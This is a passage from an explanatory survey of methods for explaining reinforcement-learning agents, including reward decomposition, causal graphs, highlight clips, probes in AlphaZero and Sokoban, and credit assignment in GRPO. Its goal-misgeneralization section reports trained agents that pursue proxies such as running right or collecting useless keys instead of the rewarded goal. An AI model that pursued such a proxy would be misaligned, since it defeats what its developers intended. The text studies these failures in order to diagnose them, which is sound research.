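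A belief map records what the agent learned to expect, which may differ from what will happen. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of experience. The poorly trained agent overestimated its chance of going bust when it took another card, so it stopped too early. A recording of its games would show the early stops but not the mistaken expectation behind them. In a taxi simulation, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, which is an actual case of the tie that the proof depends on.

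The maps quickly become large. The taxi simulation has 500 states and 6 actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs. A complete table would hold 3,000 entries for each pair, or 9 million numbers. For bigger tasks, Yau and colleagues suggest counting visits to concepts, such as positions with a pinned piece in chess. Someone would then have to choose the concepts and train a detector for each. Yau and colleagues did not test the maps on users.

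### Events at each future step

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show whether a taxi will refuel before or after it picks up a passenger. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* keeps the steps apart. It resembles the Temporal Reward Decomposition of Towers and colleagues, but it can predict any event that the user defines. If $E_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the event happens $h$ steps from now, and $Q_h(s,a)$ is the discounted number of events expected up to and including that step, then

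$$\gamma^h E_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - Q_{h-1}(s,a)$$

The method learns the totals on the right and subtracts each one from the next. For example, when the robot goes up, the expected number of falls is 0 by the end of the first move, 0.25 by the end of the second and still 0.25 by the end of the third, so all the risk comes in the second move.

The developers trained their predictors after the agent had learned its policy. This doesn't contradict the proof by Yau and colleagues, because the predictors learn from new experience in the environment and not from the Q-values alone. They forecast what the policy will lead to, but don't show what the agent expected when it learned the policy. For the nervous blackjack player, an accurate forecast would give the true risk of going bust but wouldn't explain why the player stops early.

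The test environment was a taxi simulation with a fuel tank and traffic. Each move had a 10% chance of failing but used fuel anyway. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would most likely refuel first and pick up the passenger only after about 18 steps. Comparing the two cases showed the fuel level at which the policy switches to refuelling first.

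In another state, the policy drove south, although this gave it roughly a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east would have meant refuelling first. The overall risk of running out was similar on both routes, but the eastern one incurred larger total penalties for movement and refuelling. A developer who finds that risk unacceptable could increase the penalty for an empty tank.

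The simulation was small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. The average squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, and the developers conclude that the explanations are reliable. Some individual predictions were far off, however. These are the largest errors in the predicted probabilities, averaged over ten training runs:

| Event | Actions the policy chose | Actions it rejected |
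|---|---|---|
| Dropping off the passenger | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

For most of these events, the worst errors concern rejected actions, which are the actions users ask about in "why not?" questions. The method doesn't indicate when a prediction is poor, though its developers suggest adding confidence intervals. They didn't test the explanations on users.

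Events can also describe a reward that doesn't split. Separate probabilities for an on-time and an intact parcel couldn't determine the delivery robot's average reward, but probabilities for the combinations can:

| Action | On time and intact | On time but broken | Late but intact | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rough road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

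All of the reward comes from the first column, and the other columns show how each alternative would fail. A user could see that the robot flew because the rough road always breaks the parcel and the slow road always makes it late. This explanation works even if the reward has no points for punctuality or care, but someone still has to define the events and provide a way to detect them.

### Expected and intended outcomes

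An accurate list of expected events can include many that had nothing to do with the choice. If the lower route passes a window, a robot taking that route is certain to pass it, even if the window played no part in the choice. Yau and colleagues call their maps explanations through intended outcomes, but the maps would also include the window.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether an agent intended an outcome of its action. The agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome for another action would make that other action just as good. In one of the paper's examples, a robot surgeon's patient dies during an operation. Guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery just as good for the robot, so the robot did not intend the death.

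For the robot at the fork, "up" is worth 6.08 and "down" 6.56. If the upper route were also guaranteed to pass a window, "up" would still be worth 6.08, so the robot did not go down for the window. If the robot were guaranteed to get past the stairs without falling, "up" would be worth 8.1, more than "down". The robot therefore went down partly to avoid a fall, a reason that splitting the reward could not reveal.

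It also requires more than a list of predictions, because someone has to change the outcome in a model of the environment and recalculate the agent's values. The definition refers to the agent's own model of the world, so using a simulator more accurate than the agent's expectations could lead to the wrong conclusion about the agent's intentions.

### Causal models of the task

People often explain an action by a chain of causes, such as "it built a depot so that it could support a larger army and win". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) generates such explanations from a graph of the task. Each node is a named variable, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. A person draws the graph, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

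The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine variables and four actions. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program follows the arrows from each action to the end of the graph, where the variables are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. It then compares the current state with the state in which barracks would have been the better choice. The agent has one depot and would need three, so the explanation is that it is building up depots in order to destroy more units and buildings. The program leaves out the middle links of longer chains to keep the text short.

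In the user study, 120 people watched the agent play, saw one of four kinds of explanation and then predicted its next action eight times. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| The variables an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
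| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little. None of the explanations significantly increased trust.

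These results show that the explanations help people predict the agent, but the goal in each explanation comes from the person who drew the graph. Madumal and colleagues treat the variables at the end of the graph as the agent's goals, so an explanation would contain the same goal even if the agent had learned to pursue something else. They did check how well the learned effects predicted the agent's next action. Accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II but at most 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot with continuous actions.

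*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes which links the user sees. In a preliminary study, 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. Most of these mentioned a future action that depended on the current one. The method therefore uses an added network to predict such a future action, and gives explanations of the form "A enables B, and B causes C". In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, these explanations gave better results than two simpler types.

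*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns which variables affect which, so nobody has to draw the causal graph by hand, and it can handle continuous actions. The agent also trains with this model, so the explanation is closer to what shaped its behaviour. But users can understand a learned link between two variables only if the variables have readable names, which the pixels of a camera image lack.

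### Clips of important moments

In an environment with only camera images, nobody may have listed the events or variables, but anyone can watch the agent. The difficulty is choosing what to show from hours of recordings. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes how the algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of states as a summary. A new state replaces the lowest-scoring one in the summary if it scores higher. The viewer then sees a short clip of the moves around each selected state. Since the highest-scoring moments may all look alike, a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces it if the new state scores higher.

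The formula depends on the worst action, which may be one that no sensible agent would consider. Septon and colleagues used it for their highway agents, but for Pacman they used the difference between the best and second-best actions. The choice can reverse the order of two states:

| State | Best Q-value | Second best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
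| Beside a cliff | 10 | 9.9 | −50 | 60 | 0.1 |
| At a junction | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The original formula selects the cliff, where the agent only has to avoid one terrible move, while the other formula selects the junction, where only one move is good.

Neither formula needs reward components, so both work with a terminal reward. But discounting gives more weight to choices near the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, a choice that changes the chance of success by 50 percentage points, 40 steps before the end, has an importance of $0.5 \times 0.95^{40} \approx 0.064$. A choice that changes it by 10 points, five steps before the end, has an importance of 0.077. The summary would show the second choice because its reward is closer, even though it affects the chance of success less.

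*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes how Amir and Amir tested their summary method, HIGHLIGHTS, with three Pacman agents that had received different amounts of training. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips judged the agents' relative skill better than people who saw other kinds of summary. However, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that participants' confidence didn't always match their assessments.

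*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that large differences in value are not enough for choosing clips, and it adds other criteria, some of which select whole sequences of states.

Clips can also help people compare two agents. Two self-driving cars might both brake for pedestrians and differ only in how they merge into traffic, so their separate summaries could look the same. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead selects states in which the two agents would choose different actions and shows what happens around those states.

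### Tracing a decision to training episodes

A clip can also come from the agent's training data. Some agents learn only from a fixed set of recordings, and a developer may want to know which recordings led to a decision. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) re-examines a method by Deshmukh and colleagues for tracing a decision to whole episodes, or trajectories. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to group similar trajectories. As *TREX* (2026) summarises the approach, the developer then trains new policies without some of the trajectories and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing ones.

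Suppose a robot learned from recordings, some of which show earlier robots falling on the stairs. If a new robot trained without those recordings goes up at the fork where the original went down, the recordings of falls are a likely reason for the original's choice. This method needs no reward components or names for events. Changing a supposed cause and observing the effect also gives stronger evidence than finding that the decision resembles an old episode.

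The comparison can still mislead. If two groups of recordings both contain falls, removing only one may leave the decision unchanged, so the method would attribute the decision to neither group. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different policies, so a changed decision may be due to chance. Repeating each run would reduce that risk, but it would add more training to a method that already has to train a new policy for every group.

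Rishav, Nath and colleagues raise another objection in their work on behaviour discovery.

Rishav and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours. A taxi's recording might include refuelling, waiting in traffic and collecting a passenger, so a developer given the whole recording still has to guess which part mattered. They propose dividing the recordings into segments of similar behaviour and attributing each action to a segment.

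### What people wrongly infer from clips

Viewers may assume that selected clips show typical behaviour. Septon and colleagues picked their highway states from 2,000 simulated runs, and an algorithm that selects high-stakes states will tend to pick dangerous moments. A careful driver could look reckless in a summary of its ten closest calls. Randomly sampled clips give a better idea of ordinary driving but may contain no emergencies.

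A summary can also leave out the agent's worst blind spots, because the importance score comes from the agent's own Q-values. If a robot hasn't learned that ice is slippery, it will give similar values to crossing the ice and walking around it, so the score will be low and the summary will probably leave out the ice. Someone who sees ten well-handled emergencies may conclude that the robot is safe, even though the clips show only dangers it already recognises.

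An important state is also not necessarily a goal for the agent. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about Pacman agents that hunt ghosts. The important states for these agents were those in which Pacman was fairly close to a ghost. A viewer could correctly conclude that ghosts matter to the agent's decisions, but a clip that stops before the encounter doesn't show whether Pacman is chasing the ghost or running away from it.

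People also differ in how they generalise from the same kind of example. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants saw an agent's actions in some states and predicted its actions in others. Some inferred a goal, such as taking "the shortest path to the nearest blue square". Others copied a pattern, and one participant "followed the behavior of the closest tile". Two viewers of the same accurate summary can therefore expect different behaviour in a new situation.

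Even viewers who look for a goal may infer the wrong one. For the robot whose door always stood at the end of a blue carpet, every successful clip fits both heading for the door and following the carpet. A clip from a building where the carpet leads away from the door would help distinguish the two, but more clips from the same building would not, however well an algorithm selects them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe a method by Frost and colleagues that trains a separate exploration policy to show how an agent behaves in states it didn't encounter in training. This method could reveal the difference if the exploration reaches a place where the carpet and the door are apart.

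## Explaining from the agent's internal representations

The robot that may have learned to follow blue carpet instead of heading for the door is invented, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained real agents that made the same kind of mistake. An agent's learned objective is what it pursues after training. When that objective differs from the agent's reward, even a perfect account of the reward gives the wrong reason for the agent's actions.

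### One reward, several objectives

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

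The coin is the only source of reward here, so the reward does not need to be split. A reward chart for "run right" would have one bar, labelled "coin". The critic, the network that predicts future reward, would set its height. The researchers compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The "coin" bar would therefore be tallest beside the far wall even if the coin were elsewhere.

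The critic was also a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just in front of it, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through. The policy network had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Reward decomposition for actor-critic agents splits the critic's predictions, so here it would have attributed the behaviour to an objective the policy network didn't have.

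The name of a reward component can mislead too. In a maze task, the researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. A chart would have labelled the reward "line", even though the mouse had learned to look for yellow.

In a third task, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. The reward function has no term for keys, so splitting it into parts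 could not have revealed that the agent would pursue them in this way.

The agent's objective depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct behaviour from an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward. All of these agents trained on a reward for the coin alone, so nobody could have told from the reward function which would run past it.

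### How a linear probe works

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a named concept from these numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the robot at the fork keeps track of stairs on its left. She runs it through many corridors, records the activations $g$ of one layer at every step, and labels each step according to whether there were stairs on the left. The probe then learns a weight for each activation, so that the probability

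$$P(\text{stairs on the left}) = \sigma(w^\top g + b)$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With two activations of 0.8 and −0.2, weights of 2 and 1, and $b = -1$, the sum is 0.4 and the probability is 60%. The researcher then tests the probe in new corridors.

A probe might score well only because it has learned to recognise stairs itself. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and train another one on the raw input for comparison. If the probe on the activations does better, the network has made the concept easier to read. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that the network can't have added any information. They compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand.

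The last step is to find out whether the agent uses the concept. The researcher adds the probe's weights to the activations, which in the example raises the sum from 0.4 to 5.4 and the probability of "stairs on the left" to more than 99%. The researcher then watches the robot in a corridor that has no stairs. If it now avoids the left side, the representation affects its choices.

Like clips, probes can't distinguish the door from the blue carpet if the carpet always leads to the door in the recordings, because "the door is on the left" and "the carpet leads left" then have the same labels.

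### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its only outside feedback was the result of each game. McGrath and colleagues looked inside its network for concepts that people use to explain chess moves.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 games of human chess and labelled them automatically. Some labels came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose formulas score material, king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, covering forks, pins and pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training. For comparison, they also trained probes on the board position and on random numbers.

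The probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the board. When the researchers trained AlphaZero a second time, the concepts developed in a remarkably similar way. They also tried to predict the network's estimate of the game's outcome, $v$, from a set of concepts $c_j$:

$$v(\text{position}) \approx \sum_j w_j\, c_j(\text{position})$$

Early in training, material was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

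AlphaZero's reward has no parts, such as points for king safety, so this sum isn't a reward decomposition, although it looks like one. The weights show which concepts go along with a high estimate. If two concepts tend to rise together, the weights can be as ambiguous as those for accuracy and length in a reward model. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation, not causation. They also studied the network without the search that AlphaZero uses to look ahead, so the probes cover only part of how it picks a move.

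### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

The chess probes could find only concepts that somebody had already written down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that chess players didn't have yet. In any position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others, and they assumed that a concept underlies the choice. They looked for a direction in the activations, with as few nonzero entries as possible, along which the selected line scores higher than the rejected ones at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the comparison.

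Most of these directions were useless, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught to another network. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in positions that illustrated the concept. They kept a direction only if this student then chose the right moves in new positions of the same type and improved more than a student trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To select concepts that were new to people, they also required each one to be easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

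Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then studied example positions. In one, most players would capture with the rook and continue on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's choices, all four players were better at finding its moves in positions that illustrated the concepts.

This provides a reason that applies to several positions and lies between a single move and winning the game. Reward decomposition cannot provide such a reason when the only reward is terminal. However, the concepts had no names, and the players learned them from examples. Four players is also a small sample, and a player could match more of AlphaZero's moves after learning a related pattern instead of the one in the network. Schut and colleagues also tested concepts that people had already labelled. When they strengthened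 a concept's direction in the activations, AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves these puzzles with neither a model of the game nor a search procedure built in.

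The agent receives rewards throughout the puzzle, not only at the end. It gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for completing the puzzle and −0.01 at every step. A chart of these components could show that a move will eventually bring a box to a target, but not which box or by what route.

The agent's network keeps 32 activations for every square of the board in each of three layers, and it updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from one square's activations, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They got the labels by letting the agent finish the puzzle. These are the results for the second layer, where 1 is a perfect score:

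| What happens to a box on the square | Probe on the activations | Probe on the square itself |
|---|---|---|
| No later push | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Push up | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Push down | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Push left | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Push right | 0.92 | 0.31 |

On most squares the agent never pushes a box again, so the probe on the raw square scores well in the first row by nearly always predicting no further push. It is a weak baseline because the contents of one square carry little information about the route. When both probes also received the surrounding squares, the raw-input probe's scores for the four directions rose to about 0.4, but the probe on the activations still scored about 0.93.

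The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed as the agent appeared to discover that they were blocked. The researchers also made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra updates. After the wait, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it takes the shorter option. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. As a comparison, they used random directions of similar size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way:

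| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer walk, probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Longer walk, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Longer push, probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Longer push, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the sets of random directions, and some sets worked fairly often, but the probe's directions did much better on average. A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole puzzle.

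The researchers also improved the agent's play. In another 200 levels, pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks a corridor the agent still needs. The agent solved none of these levels without waiting first, but it solved some once the researchers added the missing part of the plan.

These tests can also count against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues rejected the idea that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, because probes that predicted its action one to ten steps ahead from its internal representations did only slightly better than probes that predicted it from the board.

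*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a similar network and tested probes on hard levels that require long-term plans. The researchers also replaced the network's final layers with probes, which let the network play on boards larger than those it had trained on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how such a network extends a plan from square to square. In one test, the researchers changed the weights so that the plan could spread further without fading, and the agent solved the level.

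A decoded plan can show that an agent is walking away from a box to push it from the other side. But the plan shows only where the agent is going, not why it is going there. In the CoinRun training levels, where the coin is at the far wall, a planned route to that wall would fit both an agent that pursues the coin and one that only runs right.

### Saliency maps

Saliency maps start from the input instead of the activations. One common method blurs each part of the screen in turn and marks the parts where blurring changes the agent's choice most.

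In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can open a tunnel through it. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that agents learn to aim for tunnels. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes how Atrey and colleagues tested this by mirroring the bricks near the tunnel. If the agent were aiming for tunnels, the map should have highlighted the mirrored tunnel as well, but the highlight vanished.

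Langosco and colleagues made similar maps for the CoinRun critic. The maps marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, which fits the critic's predictions. But a viewer who concluded from them that the agent was trying to reach the wall would have been wrong, because the agent ran straight through it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the learned objective without looking inside the network. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes it as working out an agent's reward function, or goal, from its policy and how the environment responds to actions. The inferred reward would explain the agent's behaviour but may differ from the one its developer used.

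In one version, the researcher lists possible rewards and uses Bayes' rule to update how likely each one is:

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\, P(R)$$

Here $\tau$ is the route the agent took and $P(\tau \mid R)$ is how likely an agent pursuing reward $R$ would be to take it. Suppose the researcher thinks the robot is equally likely to want the door or the carpet. In every training building, a robot with either goal would take the same route, so the probabilities stay at 50% however many routes she records. Then she tries a building where the carpet leads away from the door, and the robot follows the carpet. If a carpet-seeking robot would do that 90% of the time and a door-seeking one 10% of the time, the probability that the robot wants the carpet rises to 90%.

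Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh for two reasons why behaviour may not identify a single reward. First, some rewards rank all policies in the same way. For example, doubling every reward value or adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change what the agent should do, so no experiment could tell such rewards apart. Second, some rewards, such as those for the door and the carpet, differ in what the agent should do only in situations that nobody has recorded, so better tests can tell them apart.

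The method also has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Yau and colleagues' poorly trained blackjack player had inaccurate expectations. A researcher who assumed it knew the odds would wrongly infer that it especially disliked going bust.

An agent may have no consistent goal at all. Langosco and colleagues tested for this in a small grid by calculating from an agent's route how likely it was to be trying to reach some square rather than following a rule without any goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that kept going to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

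Even a correctly inferred reward can be unreadable if the researcher represents it with a neural network, which again gives only a single score. A weighted list of features is easier to read, but somebody has to choose them. *Causal State Distillation* mentions a method by Bica and colleagues that interprets an expert's decisions by inferring a reward over "what if" outcomes, and notes that this reward has to be linear in the features of the data.

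### What probes miss

*General agents contain world models* points out that ordinary probing assumes a list of things the agent might represent. A researcher who probes the CoinRun agent for "distance to the coin" will not discover that its learned goal is to move right. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also apply to reward models, find features without such a list, but a person or a language model then has to name them.

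Few studies explain a whole decision. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* observes that earlier work on chess, Othello and mazes found concepts or particular mechanisms, but not the complete algorithm the network had learned. For language-model agents, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A web agent gets a new input after every click. The paper studies web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist.

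Work on vehicles and robots is at an early stage. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains probes to detect a driving agent's plan and its predictions about the vehicles around it. With both kinds of probe, a developer could learn that a car braked because the agent predicted a van would pull out, even if the van never did. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) tries to steer robot controllers through their internal features, and reports relatively little such work in robotics.

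### When the agent doesn't act on what it represents

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between the information three language models had and the information they used when choosing actions in two tasks. One task was a five-by-five grid with obstacles, where the model could see only the neighbouring squares and had to remember the rest. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives a terminal reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the customer's request.

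For the grid, the researchers calculated the length of the shortest remaining route after each possible move, using only what the model had seen so far, and trained a probe to predict these lengths. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each of several product clicks, recorded the average result for each click, and trained a probe to tell which of two clicks was better.

On the grid, the probe found the best move in about 98% of states for the smallest model, while the model chose correctly in about 41%. Across the three models, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of grid states and in 40% to 44% of WebShop states. The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 2% of grid states and 13% of WebShop states. An explanation based on the probe might therefore describe a move the model didn't make, such as going left because that way was shorter, when the model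 went right.

Some of this gap may come from the probe's training, because the probe learned from 1,200 maps with the correct answers, while the model had only its instructions. Luo and colleagues show that the probe also did well where an obstacle made a detour necessary, so it did more than measure straight-line distance. This makes it more likely that the model had worked out the routes, but the probe's training may still have helped.

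Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had worked in Sokoban, but it had small and inconsistent effects here. A different direction, learned from how activations change when one action becomes better than another, influenced the models' choices more reliably, particularly in later layers, and raised the largest model's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452. The direction that best reveals a concept is therefore not always the one that most affects the model's choices. All three models were following written instructions and had not been trained on the rewards in these tasks, so the two directions might differ less in an agent that had.

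## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

The language models in the last experiment only had instructions to follow. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a long answer, usually reasoning followed by a result, and gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts the result and 0 if it doesn't. For a maths problem, the checker compares the result with the known solution, and for a programming task it runs the code on a set of tests.

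As in RLHF, one answer is an episode, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. A pass-or-fail reward is easier to understand than a reward model's score, because "the tests passed" has a clear meaning. But it comes only once, after thousands of tokens. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) connects such late and sparse rewards with the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned the reward.

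### The same credit for every token

Group-relative methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) largely sidestep that problem. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If the advantage $A_i$ is positive, training makes all the tokens in answer $i$ more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, each time splitting 24 into 20 and 4:

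| Answer | 17 × 20 | 17 × 4 | Sum | Reward | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 | 68 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 340 | 68 | 418 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 340 | 58 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 350 | 58 | 408 | 1 | +1 |

Answer D gets both products wrong, but the errors cancel and the checker accepts it. The correct product, 340, appears in three answers and its credits add up to −1, while the wrong product, 350, appears once and gets +1. Training on this group alone would push the model towards 350.

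Over many groups, training should reinforce the correct product more than wrong ones, because answers that contain it pass more often. But the method doesn't record this anywhere a developer could look it up. GRPO also works without a critic, as *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* points out, so there are no Q-values to split into components. Even the credit for a whole answer depends on the rest of its group. A passing answer gets +1 if half the group passes, but about +3.9 if it is the only one of 16 to pass.

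A developer can recover some of the missing information by experiment. She keeps the first line of an answer, has the model finish it 100 times, and then repeats the test with a different first line. If 90 continuations pass after "340" and 5 pass after "350", the correct line raises the pass rate by 85 percentage points. Testing every line of a 500-line answer this way would take 50,000 continuations, even with only one version of each line. Return redistribution is meant to learn such credits with less sampling. The developer would then know which lines raised the chance of passing, but not why the model wrote them.

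### Rewards with parts

Designers can put readable parts back into the reward by scoring an answer on a list of criteria, called a rubric. Suppose a model has to summarise a contract:

| Criterion | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names both parties (2 points) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the end date (3 points) | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Stays under 100 words (1 point) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

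The last column is a reward difference explanation that correctly shows why summary 1 got the higher grade. But a training method that receives only the totals gives every token of summary 1 the same credit, including the rambling that broke the word limit.

The video study, in which a pass-or-fail reward helped with mazes but not with FlowFree, also tried rewards with parts. The last column shows the success rates they produced:

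| Puzzle | Before | After, pass-or-fail reward | After, reward with parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

In FlowFree, the model has to join pairs of coloured endpoints with paths that don't cross. The researchers used groups of 16 videos. If the untrained model had a 2.4% chance of solving each FlowFree puzzle, only about a third of the groups would contain a success, and the rest would produce no advantages. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on easy puzzles. For mazes, nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. A reward with parts gives different scores to different failures, so the model can learn from a group in which nothing succeeds. Adding parts to the reward did not improve results on mazes, where the pass-or-fail reward already worked.

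The parts were not always a sum. The maze reward multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for not crossing walls. The researchers chose this form because it gives high scores only to paths that meet both conditions. It has the same structure as the parcel that must arrive on time and intact, so separate Q-values for the two conditions wouldn't add up to the total. FlowFree does use a weighted sum:

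$$R = 0.15\,R_{\text{valid}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{endpoints}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{connected}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{filled}}$$

The largest weight is for keeping the given endpoints in place, which a video can do without drawing any paths. A chart of these parts would be readable, but it would describe a scoring scheme the designers chose to make learning possible rather than their actual goal, a solved puzzle.

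With rewards for intermediate steps, a checker scores each line of an answer separately. In the multiplication example, it would mark D's first two lines wrong and its last line right, since 350 + 58 is 408. D would get 1 point out of 3, the lowest score in the group, although it passed the original test. If the credit for each line were its score minus the group's average for that line, "340" would get +0.25 and "350" would get −0.75. These credits show where each answer went wrong.

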